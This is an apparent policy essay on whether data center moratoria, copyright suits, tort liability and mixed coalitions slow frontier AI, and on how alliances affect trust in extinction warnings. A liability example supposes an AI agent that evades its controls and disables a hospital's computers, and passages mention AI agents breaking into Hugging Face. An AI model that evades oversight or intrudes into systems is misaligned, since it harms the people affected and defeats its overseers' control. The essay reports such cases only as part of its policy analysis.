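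### What local bans have stopped so far

Local bans seem likely to delay little data center construction even in total, which weakens the argument that small delays add up. In October, when there were more than 300 local moratoria, SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in the affected areas, but expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 22 days of construction at the 2027 rate, and the companies may still build all of it. The other moratoria tended to cover the wrong site, permit or period to delay a project.

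One reason is that places often ban data centers when nobody is about to build one. Knuhtsen and colleagues pointed to four Indiana counties that had passed moratoria without having any data centers. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned, about what the country builds in an hour. As of June, SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, who would notice if it missed large delays.

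SemiAnalysis left the Texas pause out of its October count, though Texas was where a pause could have mattered most. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott went beyond the August pause on powering up large new sites and told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centers. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that some permits still went through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 construction approvals. Abbott lost his reelection race on November 3. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, including one for a roughly 750-megawatt gas plant to power a SpaceX data center.

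The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections. She wants union labor on the projects, an end to subsidies, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, and a say for communities in where the buildings go. A company that met all of these conditions could still train any model it liked.

Developers can also move projects that meet local opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and uses it to argue that only national limits can work. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the midterms to shift investment between states in a similar way, but on a larger scale. He also expects AI to become more expensive as developers settle for worse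 locations and wait longer for electricity. Local opposition can therefore raise the industry's costs even when it doesn't reduce the number of data centers.

### Training sites and inference sites

Masley knows of no local ban that has affected a campus used for frontier training. There are perhaps a dozen of these campuses, often far from any neighbors who might object. Most blocked sites would have run finished models for users, so he thinks the bans mainly make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the models keep improving. People would then have less experience of what AI can do, which he considers bad for safety overall.

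Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, in OpenAI's Stargate data center program, comes closest to being a counterexample. Oracle told investors in June that it would hand over the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to have no power before 2029.

The developers had planned two gas plants and requested a limit for each of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but those still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review after the pipeline company failed to get a sign-off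 on historic sites.

Ordinary environmental and land-use law, with help from organized opponents, seems to have delayed a very large AI campus by about two years. Knuhtsen and colleagues say this is rare for a well-funded project. It isn't clear that the campus would have been used to train frontier models, and OpenAI has other sites, so its next model won't necessarily be delayed by as long.

Masley names one training site with angry neighbors, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The Southaven clean air case could directly interrupt frontier training if the judge shut down the unpermitted turbines that power Colossus's successor, Colossus 2. The interruption might last only until xAI found other power or installed the pollution controls that residents want.

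Blocking inference sites could still slow training if companies had to split a limited supply of chips between training and inference. MacCarthy and Klaus expect this to happen. They think scarcer computing power will make training more expensive and less likely to pay off, so developers will give up what they call a foolish race and concentrate on inference, which brings in the revenue. They also believe existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. But a company that believes its survival depends on having the best model might do the opposite, and raise prices or limit users to keep training. The public would then lose access, as Masley fears.

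### Settlements and investors

Copyright claims could slow frontier AI by making it more expensive, but the largest settlement so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion, is small compared with what developers spend. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, plans to spend 16 times as much, $24 billion, on the Texas data center whose gas plant won a permit in November. The largest technology companies set aside $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, or $1.5 billion about every 18 hours. Anthropic is smaller than some of those companies, but according to MacCarthy and Klaus it hopes to sell shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, about a thousand times the settlement.

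A ruling that companies need permission to train on any copyrighted work would matter far more than a settlement over piracy. Developers would have to buy licenses, do without the material or generate more of their own data, which they can already do in some fields. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Generating data is easier in games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, than in law or medicine.

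Lawsuits and bans might also frighten investors. When AI stocks crashed in November 2026, President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that the trouble began earlier. On October 14, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17 percent the following week. Investors seem to have worried more about weak revenue than about local opposition to data centers.

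Opposition could even help the companies. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy and Klaus quote, says it "might save them from themselves". If developers are planning ten times as many data centers as they can use, blocking the surplus would save them money without reducing frontier training.

### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Some liability proposals address catastrophic risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil points out that courts could never collect compensation for most of the harm he expects AI to cause. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any insurance policy. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and argues that companies take too many of them because they will never have to pay.

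He wants to make companies pay earlier, through punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation. Courts would award them when AI causes a harm that is small enough to compensate but related to an uninsurable risk, and would base the amount on the catastrophe that could have happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases an AI agent that evades its controls and shuts down a hospital's computers, causing $50 million in damage. Experts persuade the jury that the release carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people. If the court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion. If only one such release in ten leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages should be about $10 billion, so that a company deciding whether to release the agent can expect to pay $1 billion on average. A faulty billing program that caused the same outage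 would cost its maker only the $50 million. The measure is targeted because the extra damages would apply only to systems that risk catastrophe.

Companies might respond by preventing embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil admits this in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article. He would therefore award extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. By that test, the Raines' lawsuit over their son's death would probably bring little in extra damages, because teaching a chatbot to respond better to suicidal users does little to keep AI under human control. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face looks much closer to the kind of case Weil has in mind.

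Weil also prefers strict liability, which courts already apply to some abnormally dangerous activities, to the usual negligence rule. Under that rule, injured people have to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one. He would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a company could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. This is useful when a company's leaders underestimate the danger, because a more cautious outsider has to agree.

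American courts could not easily adopt the whole plan. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the hospital example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes. In February 2026 he was still arguing for liability as the "central pillar of AI governance", according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

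The plan also depends on AI causing smaller, related harms before it causes a catastrophe, because otherwise there will be no lawsuit in which to award the damages. Weil concedes this in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. He also concedes that one company's progress can push its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that courts couldn't reasonably make the first company pay for what the rivals then do.

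### When poor aim is an objection

If a measure is fully justified for other reasons, and its supporters never claimed it would prevent human extinction, its failure to target dangerous AI doesn't count against it. A company should get a permit before it runs gas turbines, and should pay for the power lines it needs, even if neither requirement delays a dangerous model.

Having little effect on safety does count against a measure that isn't worth having for other reasons. Suppose a town would gain more from a data center's taxes than it would lose from the noise, and a safety advocate asks it to refuse anyway for the sake of AI safety. If refusing only moves the same building to the next county, or delays AI by nine hours, which is too short for researchers to learn much about controlling it, the town has given up money for almost no benefit.

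Safety advocates also have limited time and money, so they need to compare working on a county moratorium with their other options. Someone who supports the moratorium for local reasons doesn't need to make that comparison. A group that raises money by telling donors that local bans give safety research more time should be able to estimate how much. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gain would usually be hours or days.

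## Whether association with other grievances discredits safety warnings

If a local ban delays frontier AI by only hours or days, even a slight loss of trust in warnings about catastrophe could harm safety advocates more than the delay helps them. Masley and Leicht base their prediction of such a loss on experience and political judgment. Experiments on messages about AI, climate protests, animal rights groups and corporate front groups bear on parts of the question. Most measured how worried people were or which group they supported, and few measured whether people trusted the person giving the warning.

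### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

Some critics of safety advocates worry, conversely, that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

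Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI escaping human control. A second read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. The table gives the average change in ratings after people read the extinction headlines.

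| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. To account for this, they also applied a stricter standard. Only both increases in the first row and the 0.18 change in the second clearly met it. The drop of 0.42, the only sign that extinction stories might distract people, narrowly missed it, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce the drop.

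This is reassuring for residents with a safety advocate on their side, because a speaker who mentions extinction at a hearing probably won't make the audience care less about exhaust fumes. But the participants read a few headlines once, and no speaker was asking for their trust. Hoes and Gilardi also don't report whether reading about present harms makes people take extinction less seriously, which is closer to what critics of the alliance fear.

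### The harms that move people to act

The British study that Ng cites in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* offers a clue about that reverse effect. Ng doesn't name the study, but it is almost certainly a trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. According to a policy advocate familiar with the results, reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. The advocate guesses that people need to picture how a catastrophe would happen before they worry about it. If so, a concrete grievance can sometimes make people more receptive to warnings about extinction, though concern about weapons that kill without human oversight is much closer to those warnings than a complaint about water bills is.

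The trial mainly measured people's willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, reports that 3,467 British adults took part. The researchers scored how willing people were to act after reading about each harm. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests the scale is relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean 14 percent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

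People were most concerned about warfare, as The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) also notes, but they were most willing to act on the environment. The policy advocate reports that angry people were more likely to act, while anxious people were not. This may be part of the reason warnings about extinction have trouble prompting action. A resident can be angry with a particular company and go to a meeting about it, but the prospect of everyone dying mostly makes people anxious.

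Ng distrusts this kind of research, but Social Change Lab was at least open about its purpose. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It also warned that messages that work in a survey might not work outside one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reached a similar result on extinction, though not on jobs. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and harm to children motivated them most, while existential risk motivated them least in every demographic group. The work came partly from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The group wants safety campaigns to succeed, so it had little reason to want extinction to rank last, although marketers do have a reason to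 conclude that these campaigns need better marketing.

The forum essay makes the same point by comparing two events. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to a London march in February 2026, its largest protest so far. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. The comparison shows why a safety advocate might be tempted to talk only about the data center, but it isn't a fair test of the two messages, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching and the Pennsylvanians had a specific decision to influence.

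People who rank extinction last don't necessarily distrust the warnings or think that anyone is lying to them. Extinction may seem unlikely, far off or beyond their control. They don't seem to find the underlying ideas absurd. In the first wave of a survey by NORC at the University of Chicago, 71 percent of Americans said that AI smarter than humans at most tasks was already here or likely, and 77 percent said the same of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend.

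The essay also cites a Seismic finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, even as warnings about it increased. If the two surveys are comparable, the fall could be due to the association of safety warnings with other grievances, to familiarity with chatbots, or to two more years in which nothing catastrophic happened.

Events in September 2026 are harder to fit with the idea that the public had stopped listening. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or far higher. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set it off. By then Americans had been arguing about data centers for more than a year, and Sanders had spent months linking them to extinction. This did not keep people from taking Coxon seriously.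 But he might have had an even larger audience without those arguments, and he was an unusually credible messenger because he was an insider who had given up his job.

Only one of these studies put data centers and catastrophe into the same message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. One story worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophe.

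This is encouraging for an open alliance, because the listeners heard the everyday grievances and the fear of catastrophe from the same source and didn't reject either. But focus groups are small, and a professional had arranged the story so that each part led to the next. A speaker at a county hearing who jumps from water pressure to human extinction may not be received as well.

There is little sign in British opinion that the causes conflict. *UK Compass* reports on a survey of 2,774 British adults, in which the public preferred safety to economic opportunity on all six issues it covered, including independent oversight, copyright and child safety. Views were broadly consistent across demographic groups. A British safety advocate who defends artists' copyright is therefore taking a popular position, whether or not it helps the larger cause.

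### PauseAI's recruits

PauseAI has tried to recruit people through other grievances. One of its organizers used to think that anyone who joined for any reason would eventually come to worry about human extinction, just as some people become vegan for environmental reasons and later come to share the moral objections to eating animals. This seemed to the organizer an efficient way to grow, because more people would listen to an argument about something other than extinction.

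The people who ran Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but by this account nobody responded. A few media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. The organizer still isn't sure why these efforts failed. Perhaps artists already had their own lawsuits and campaigns, and a pause on new models wouldn't have paid them for work that companies had already used.

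The organizer now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does, and wants to use current events to bring it up. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the protesters gave extinction as a main reason to care in their signs, speeches and a comic skit.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, by contrast, estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, and sees a real risk that PauseAI will become a general anti-AI group. The Australian group keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. If someone raises data centers, its members try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. A reader welcomed this approach and said it was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain.

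The two accounts are compatible, because the artists ignored an invitation from outside, while the Australians had already decided to join a group that talks openly about extinction. But the director gave only an estimate, and neither account includes how many people later changed their minds, so the comparison with vegans remains mostly untested. The strategy wasted effort, but the organizer who gave up on it didn't report that copyright campaigns had made anyone trust PauseAI less.

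### Extreme allies and moderate ones

Association with an unpopular ally could do more damage than association with an unrelated cause. Transformer reported that the man arrested over the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but many people will have heard only about the connection.

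Research on protest gives reason to worry that association with other grievances could discredit safety warnings. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who used more or less extreme tactics. The extreme ones included blocking highways and vandalizing property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for the cause itself in five. This seemed to be mainly because people no longer identified with the protesters.

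A moderate group may still benefit from having an extreme one in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about two animal rights groups. One had modest aims and demonstrated peacefully, and its description was the same for everyone. The other group's aims and tactics varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animal products, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence.

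Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group used extreme tactics and 5.01 when it didn't. In a second experiment, which used climate groups and a longer scale, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The extreme tactics seem to have made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

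Extreme demands didn't have this effect. The group that wanted to end all use of animal products was much less popular than the one that wanted better farms, with average support of 2.53 compared with 4.46, but support for the moderate group barely changed. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also made an extreme demand, but through ordinary legislative means. The animal rights experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that the bill will make milder rules either more or less popular.

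Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favored moderates because participants read about one group straight after the other, which invites comparison. With more time in between, people might remember only that animal rights activists are extreme. Opponents can also link the two groups deliberately, which may cancel or reverse the benefit. Safety advocates have opponents who do this, as the organized attacks after Coxon's resignation showed. The experiment also didn't include anything like the attack on Altman's house by someone who had spent time in the moderate group's own chat.

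Evidence from British climate protests is also mixed. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomized trial in which people who read an article about disruptive protests were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 percent from a baseline of 47 percent. But the share who considered themselves environmentalists fell by 5 percent from a baseline of 54 percent, and concern about climate change didn't measurably change. People can apparently become more supportive of a policy while identifying less with the campaigners who want it, which would be a bigger problem for someone trying to build a movement than for someone trying to pass a law.

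These experiments assume that the audience can tell the groups apart. When PauseAI asked for donations in 2026, it pointed out that it and PauseAI US are legally separate and have different leaders. A commenter replied that no disclaimer short of a new name would stop people from crediting or blaming one for what the other did. Another reader objected to social media posts by the leader of PauseAI US and refused to donate to PauseAI while the two groups shared a name. A third reader liked many of the same posts. These readers knew far more about the two groups than the public does, and the association still affected one reader's decision about donating.

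### Bundles and party loyalties

Research on climate policy suggests that a package of demands like the national moratorium can be popular until it acquires a party.

*Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) asked about 2,500 Americans to judge randomly varied policy packages. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee to a climate policy made people more likely to support it. By analogy, an AI bill might gain supporters if it also helped displaced workers. But people in this kind of experiment judge policies without reacting to the politicians behind them or seeing advertisements that attack them.

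The Green New Deal is a rough parallel because it combined climate policy with other economic and social demands. Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *The Development of Partisan Polarization over the Green New Deal*, compared surveys of registered voters from December 2018 and April 2019. In December, most voters had never heard of the plan, and 64 percent of Republicans supported it after reading a description that didn't name its backers. By April, after Ocasio-Cortez had introduced it in Congress and conservative media had attacked it, Republican support had fallen to 44 percent. More than nine in ten Democrats supported it in both surveys. Republicans who often watched Fox News had heard more about the plan and opposed it more strongly, but people choose what they watch, so this doesn't prove that the coverage changed their minds.

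Safety advocates have good reason to find this alarming. A fifth of all Republicans stopped supporting the policies in one winter because of the people associated with them, even though the policies hadn't changed. If voters came to see limits on AI as part of Ocasio-Cortez's program too, Republicans might oppose rules for frontier AI that they would have accepted from someone else.

Opposition to data centers hadn't split by party that way in 2026. In the Wisconsin poll on data centers, most Republicans and most Democrats were on the same side, and the 15-point gap between them was much smaller than the gap over the Green New Deal. Engagious also found that its story about AI worked with both conservatives and liberals.

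Politicians were sending voters mixed signals. By the spring, The Contentious Politics of AI Network described the Democrats as increasingly positioning themselves as the party against data centers. But Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had taken a strong line against AI, and the White House was attacking Utah Republicans over an AI transparency bill. Texas's Republican governor paused data center permits before the election. Republican voters who disliked data centers could find leaders in their party who agreed with them, whereas almost no Republican leaders had supported the Green New Deal.

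This could change quickly, since most of these polls and focus groups were done before the Democrats won the midterms. A safety advocate who works with residents in both parties and takes no position on the rest of the national bill is less vulnerable to a partisan split than one who campaigns for all of it.

### Admitting a second motive, or having it exposed

None of this research deals directly with motives, which are central to the charge of bad faith. The best evidence on motives comes from older studies of persuasion, most of which are not about AI.

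In a 1978 study, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students learned that he had a business background or was speaking to the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist speaking to environmentalists. Students found the same speech more persuasive when it seemed to go against the candidate's interests or his audience's. When he said what they expected, they could attribute it to bias.

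A safety advocate who attacks a data center's water use is in much the same position as the environmentalist, because anyone who knows that the advocate wants to slow AI will expect the attack and may discount it. But an advocate who tells the same audience that the water figures are exaggerated argues against their own interest, and might gain some trust. This fits Masley's advice to correct false claims. The students judged only a single speech, though, so the result may not hold for a long campaign.

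Admitting a self-interested motive can help. *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Forehand and Grier, 2003) examines how consumers react when companies support good causes. People responded worst when a company claimed to act purely for the public's benefit while it obviously stood to gain. They were less hostile when the company acknowledged its own interest. The attempt to hide the motive apparently bothered them more than the motive itself.

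The comparison with AI is imperfect because consumers expect companies to want money, so the admission confirms something they already believed. Few people at a county hearing expect a speaker to be afraid of human extinction, and some may find that admission stranger than anything they had suspected. A master's student at Oxford tested warnings about AI on 1,200 Americans and found that fear and the credibility of the message were the main factors in making people think the risk was serious. An advocate who discloses the fear awkwardly could lose some of that credibility, even if the disclosure is honest.

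Advocates who disclose a worry about extinction can also offend people by ranking their problem below it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* discusses reactions to comparing AI with other threats, as the 2023 CAIS statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, did. Such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about the other threat or because they don't find the comparison credible, but the data didn't settle whether this happens. An advocate can avoid most of this risk by saying "I also worry about extinction" without suggesting that the town's river matters less.

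Hiding the motive may work better at first. Pfau and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, had people read messages from groups whose names concealed the companies behind them. The messages moved opinion in the companies' favor. When the researchers later revealed the companies' role, the gains disappeared and people thought less of the companies. This is the closest experiment to a safety group secretly paying for a neighborhood campaign, and it suggests that the group, if exposed, would lose the local support it had won and some of its reputation.

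But it can't show what would happen to warnings about extinction. People may think less of an oil company after such a campaign, but its product doesn't depend on their trust, whereas a safety group has little to offer except its warning. Listeners who catch the group hiding one thing may doubt the rest of what it says. Or they may judge the warning separately, since they can also hear it from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. Researchers could test this by having people read a speech about electricity bills by someone who also fears extinction from AI. One group would hear about the fear from the speaker, another from a reporter who had uncovered it, and a third would not hear about it. Everyone would then say how much they believed the claims about bills and the warning about extinction.

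The evidence is fairly favorable to an advocate who is open about both safety concerns and the other grievance. Stories about AI causing extinction don't seem to distract people from present harms, one story that combined the two appealed to both conservatives and liberals, and people are more forgiving of a motive that someone admits. The main drawbacks were wasted effort and the risk of becoming identified with a political party. Critics who say that any association with data center protests will discredit safety warnings claim more than these studies support.

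The same studies are little reassurance for an advocate who hides the larger reason, because almost all of them tested messages that people had no cause to think deceptive. Exposing the deception might also damage groups that had never hidden anything. If even well-informed donors hold PauseAI responsible for PauseAI US's actions, most voters are unlikely to work out which safety group deceived them.

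## Whether broad coalitions produce or displace laws on frontier AI

Even if safety advocates lost no trust by joining an alliance, it could still leave them worse off by using up the attention or political credit needed to pass a law on frontier AI. This crowding out is hard to observe because there is no record of the bills legislators would otherwise have written. But since 2025, mixed coalitions have stopped one important federal measure, inspired others and pressed several states to act.

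### The vote of 99 to 1

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal passed the House as part of President Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas changed it so that states with AI laws would miss out on federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Before dawn on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the bill, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

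The opponents had little else in common. Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, wrote that the block would let companies sell chatbots that groom children and encourage suicide. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect performers. Her state had passed the first law against cloning musicians' voices with AI, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the block, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led them, treated it as a matter of states' rights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* also lists 40 state attorneys general and think tanks from the right and the left among the opponents. Some groups warned that a state could lose its share of $42 billion in broadband funding, and not only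 of the $500 million set aside for AI, according to an account on the Economic Security Project's website.

Some opponents of the ten-year block were thinking about much more powerful AI. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that the block would leave nobody able to respond if there was no federal plan. Safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaigned against it.

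Cruz nearly split this coalition. On the last weekend he offered Blackburn a shorter block of five years, with exemptions for child-protection laws and Tennessee's law on voices, and she accepted. Reports of the deal mention no exemption for laws about catastrophic risk, so it looked much like the bargain Leicht expects, in which advocates of popular causes get what they want and safety advocates get nothing.

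The deal fell apart within about a day. Even the exempted laws would have lost their protection if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called her office. She withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole block. Transformer gives the safety groups much of the credit. They succeeded by showing Blackburn that the deal would not do what she wanted, without having to convince her that AI might kill everyone.

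The Senate was much closer to passing a block than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and after she withdrew, he voted to remove the block himself. The vote is therefore almost no guide to how many senators would support limits on frontier AI.

It also supports Leicht's point that stopping a bill is easier than writing one. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and were trying to pass the budget without Democratic votes, so a handful of defectors could remove a provision, whereas most new laws need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. When the block failed, every opponent got what they wanted at once. Tennessee kept its law on voices, parents could keep asking their states for rules on chatbots, and safety advocates could do the same for frontier models.

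Similar groups have worked together since. UnHerd (2025) reported that by November 2025 the administration and technology lobbyists were trying to add a similar block on state AI laws to a defense bill, and that a coalition ranging from progressive Democrats to populist Republicans opposed them. Encode later joined Indivisible, Public Citizen and others in a petition urging a Massachusetts congresswoman not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws.

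In these defensive campaigns, a broad coalition helped keep states free to pass laws on frontier AI. A few legislators with much narrower bills then used that freedom. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one law in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed another, the RAISE Act, in December. Both require developers of the largest models to publish how they plan to prevent catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Even if the campaigns had failed, California might have passed its law and given up the federal money.

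### A bill that names extinction

The national data center moratorium was an attempt to turn a similar mixture of grievances into a law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- Federal officials review AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
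- Government policy prevents AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they use union labor and have the consent of nearby communities.

Congress would also have to end the ban expressly. In principle, this protects safety advocates from coalition partners who would settle for cheaper electricity. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could lower electricity bills and lift the ban without requiring any review of AI products. The review condition would last only as long as the coalition kept insisting on it.

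The bill's detailed provisions are mostly about data center buildings. The energy secretary would have to report every quarter on each center's water use, noise, emissions, wages and seven other matters, but not on what its models can do.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents this as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Read literally, though, the bill requires those laws to cover all its conditions, so a country that tested every frontier model thoroughly would still not qualify if it lacked rules on union labor or on sharing AI companies' wealth.

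Nat Purser of the technology policy group Public Knowledge criticized this in Asterisk as "American-centric, tech policy universalism" and warned that long-lasting export controls push China to make its own chips. Purser also doubts that the ban would contain construction. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, building continued elsewhere in the region, and American companies have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

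These are good objections to the policy, but they don't make it a pretext. The bill's findings include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and the question, from a 2023 open letter, of whether to risk losing control of civilization. Most of the other findings are about jobs or calls to slow down. None mentions water or household electricity bills, the issues a critic would expect the bill to use as a pretext. Sanders's office announced the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

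Sanders has also long worried about this kind of danger. In 1982, as mayor of Burlington, Vermont, he wrote to President Reagan that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet. In his op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asked whether AI threatened human control of the planet and recalled HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

A critic could reverse the accusation and say that extinction is the cover for an economic program, but the bill lists its economic conditions as openly as the danger to humanity. Purser called those conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and noted that one of Sanders's statements began with the environment and electricity costs and ended with AI safety. A senator who read the bill could reject it for mixing these motives but couldn't claim that the sponsors had hidden any of them.

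But most voters won't read the bill. The Associated Press report by Daly (2026), *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, opened by saying the bill would protect workers, consumers and the environment. Someone who read only that opening wouldn't have learned that the bill had anything to do with losing control of AI.

Moderates like Warner and Fetterman were hostile to the bill and Hawley was sympathetic, but otherwise it mostly met indifference. Brookings found that by July it had little traction in Congress, especially among Republicans and among Democrats who feared falling behind China. Leicht noted that an AI proposal from Elissa Slotkin, another moderate Democrat, hardly seemed to be about the same problems. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later called for a national moratorium, and Nancy Mace, a South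 Carolina Republican, supported one in her own state. Support for a pause on construction therefore spread beyond the bill's sponsors, though it isn't clear that support for reviewing AI models did too.

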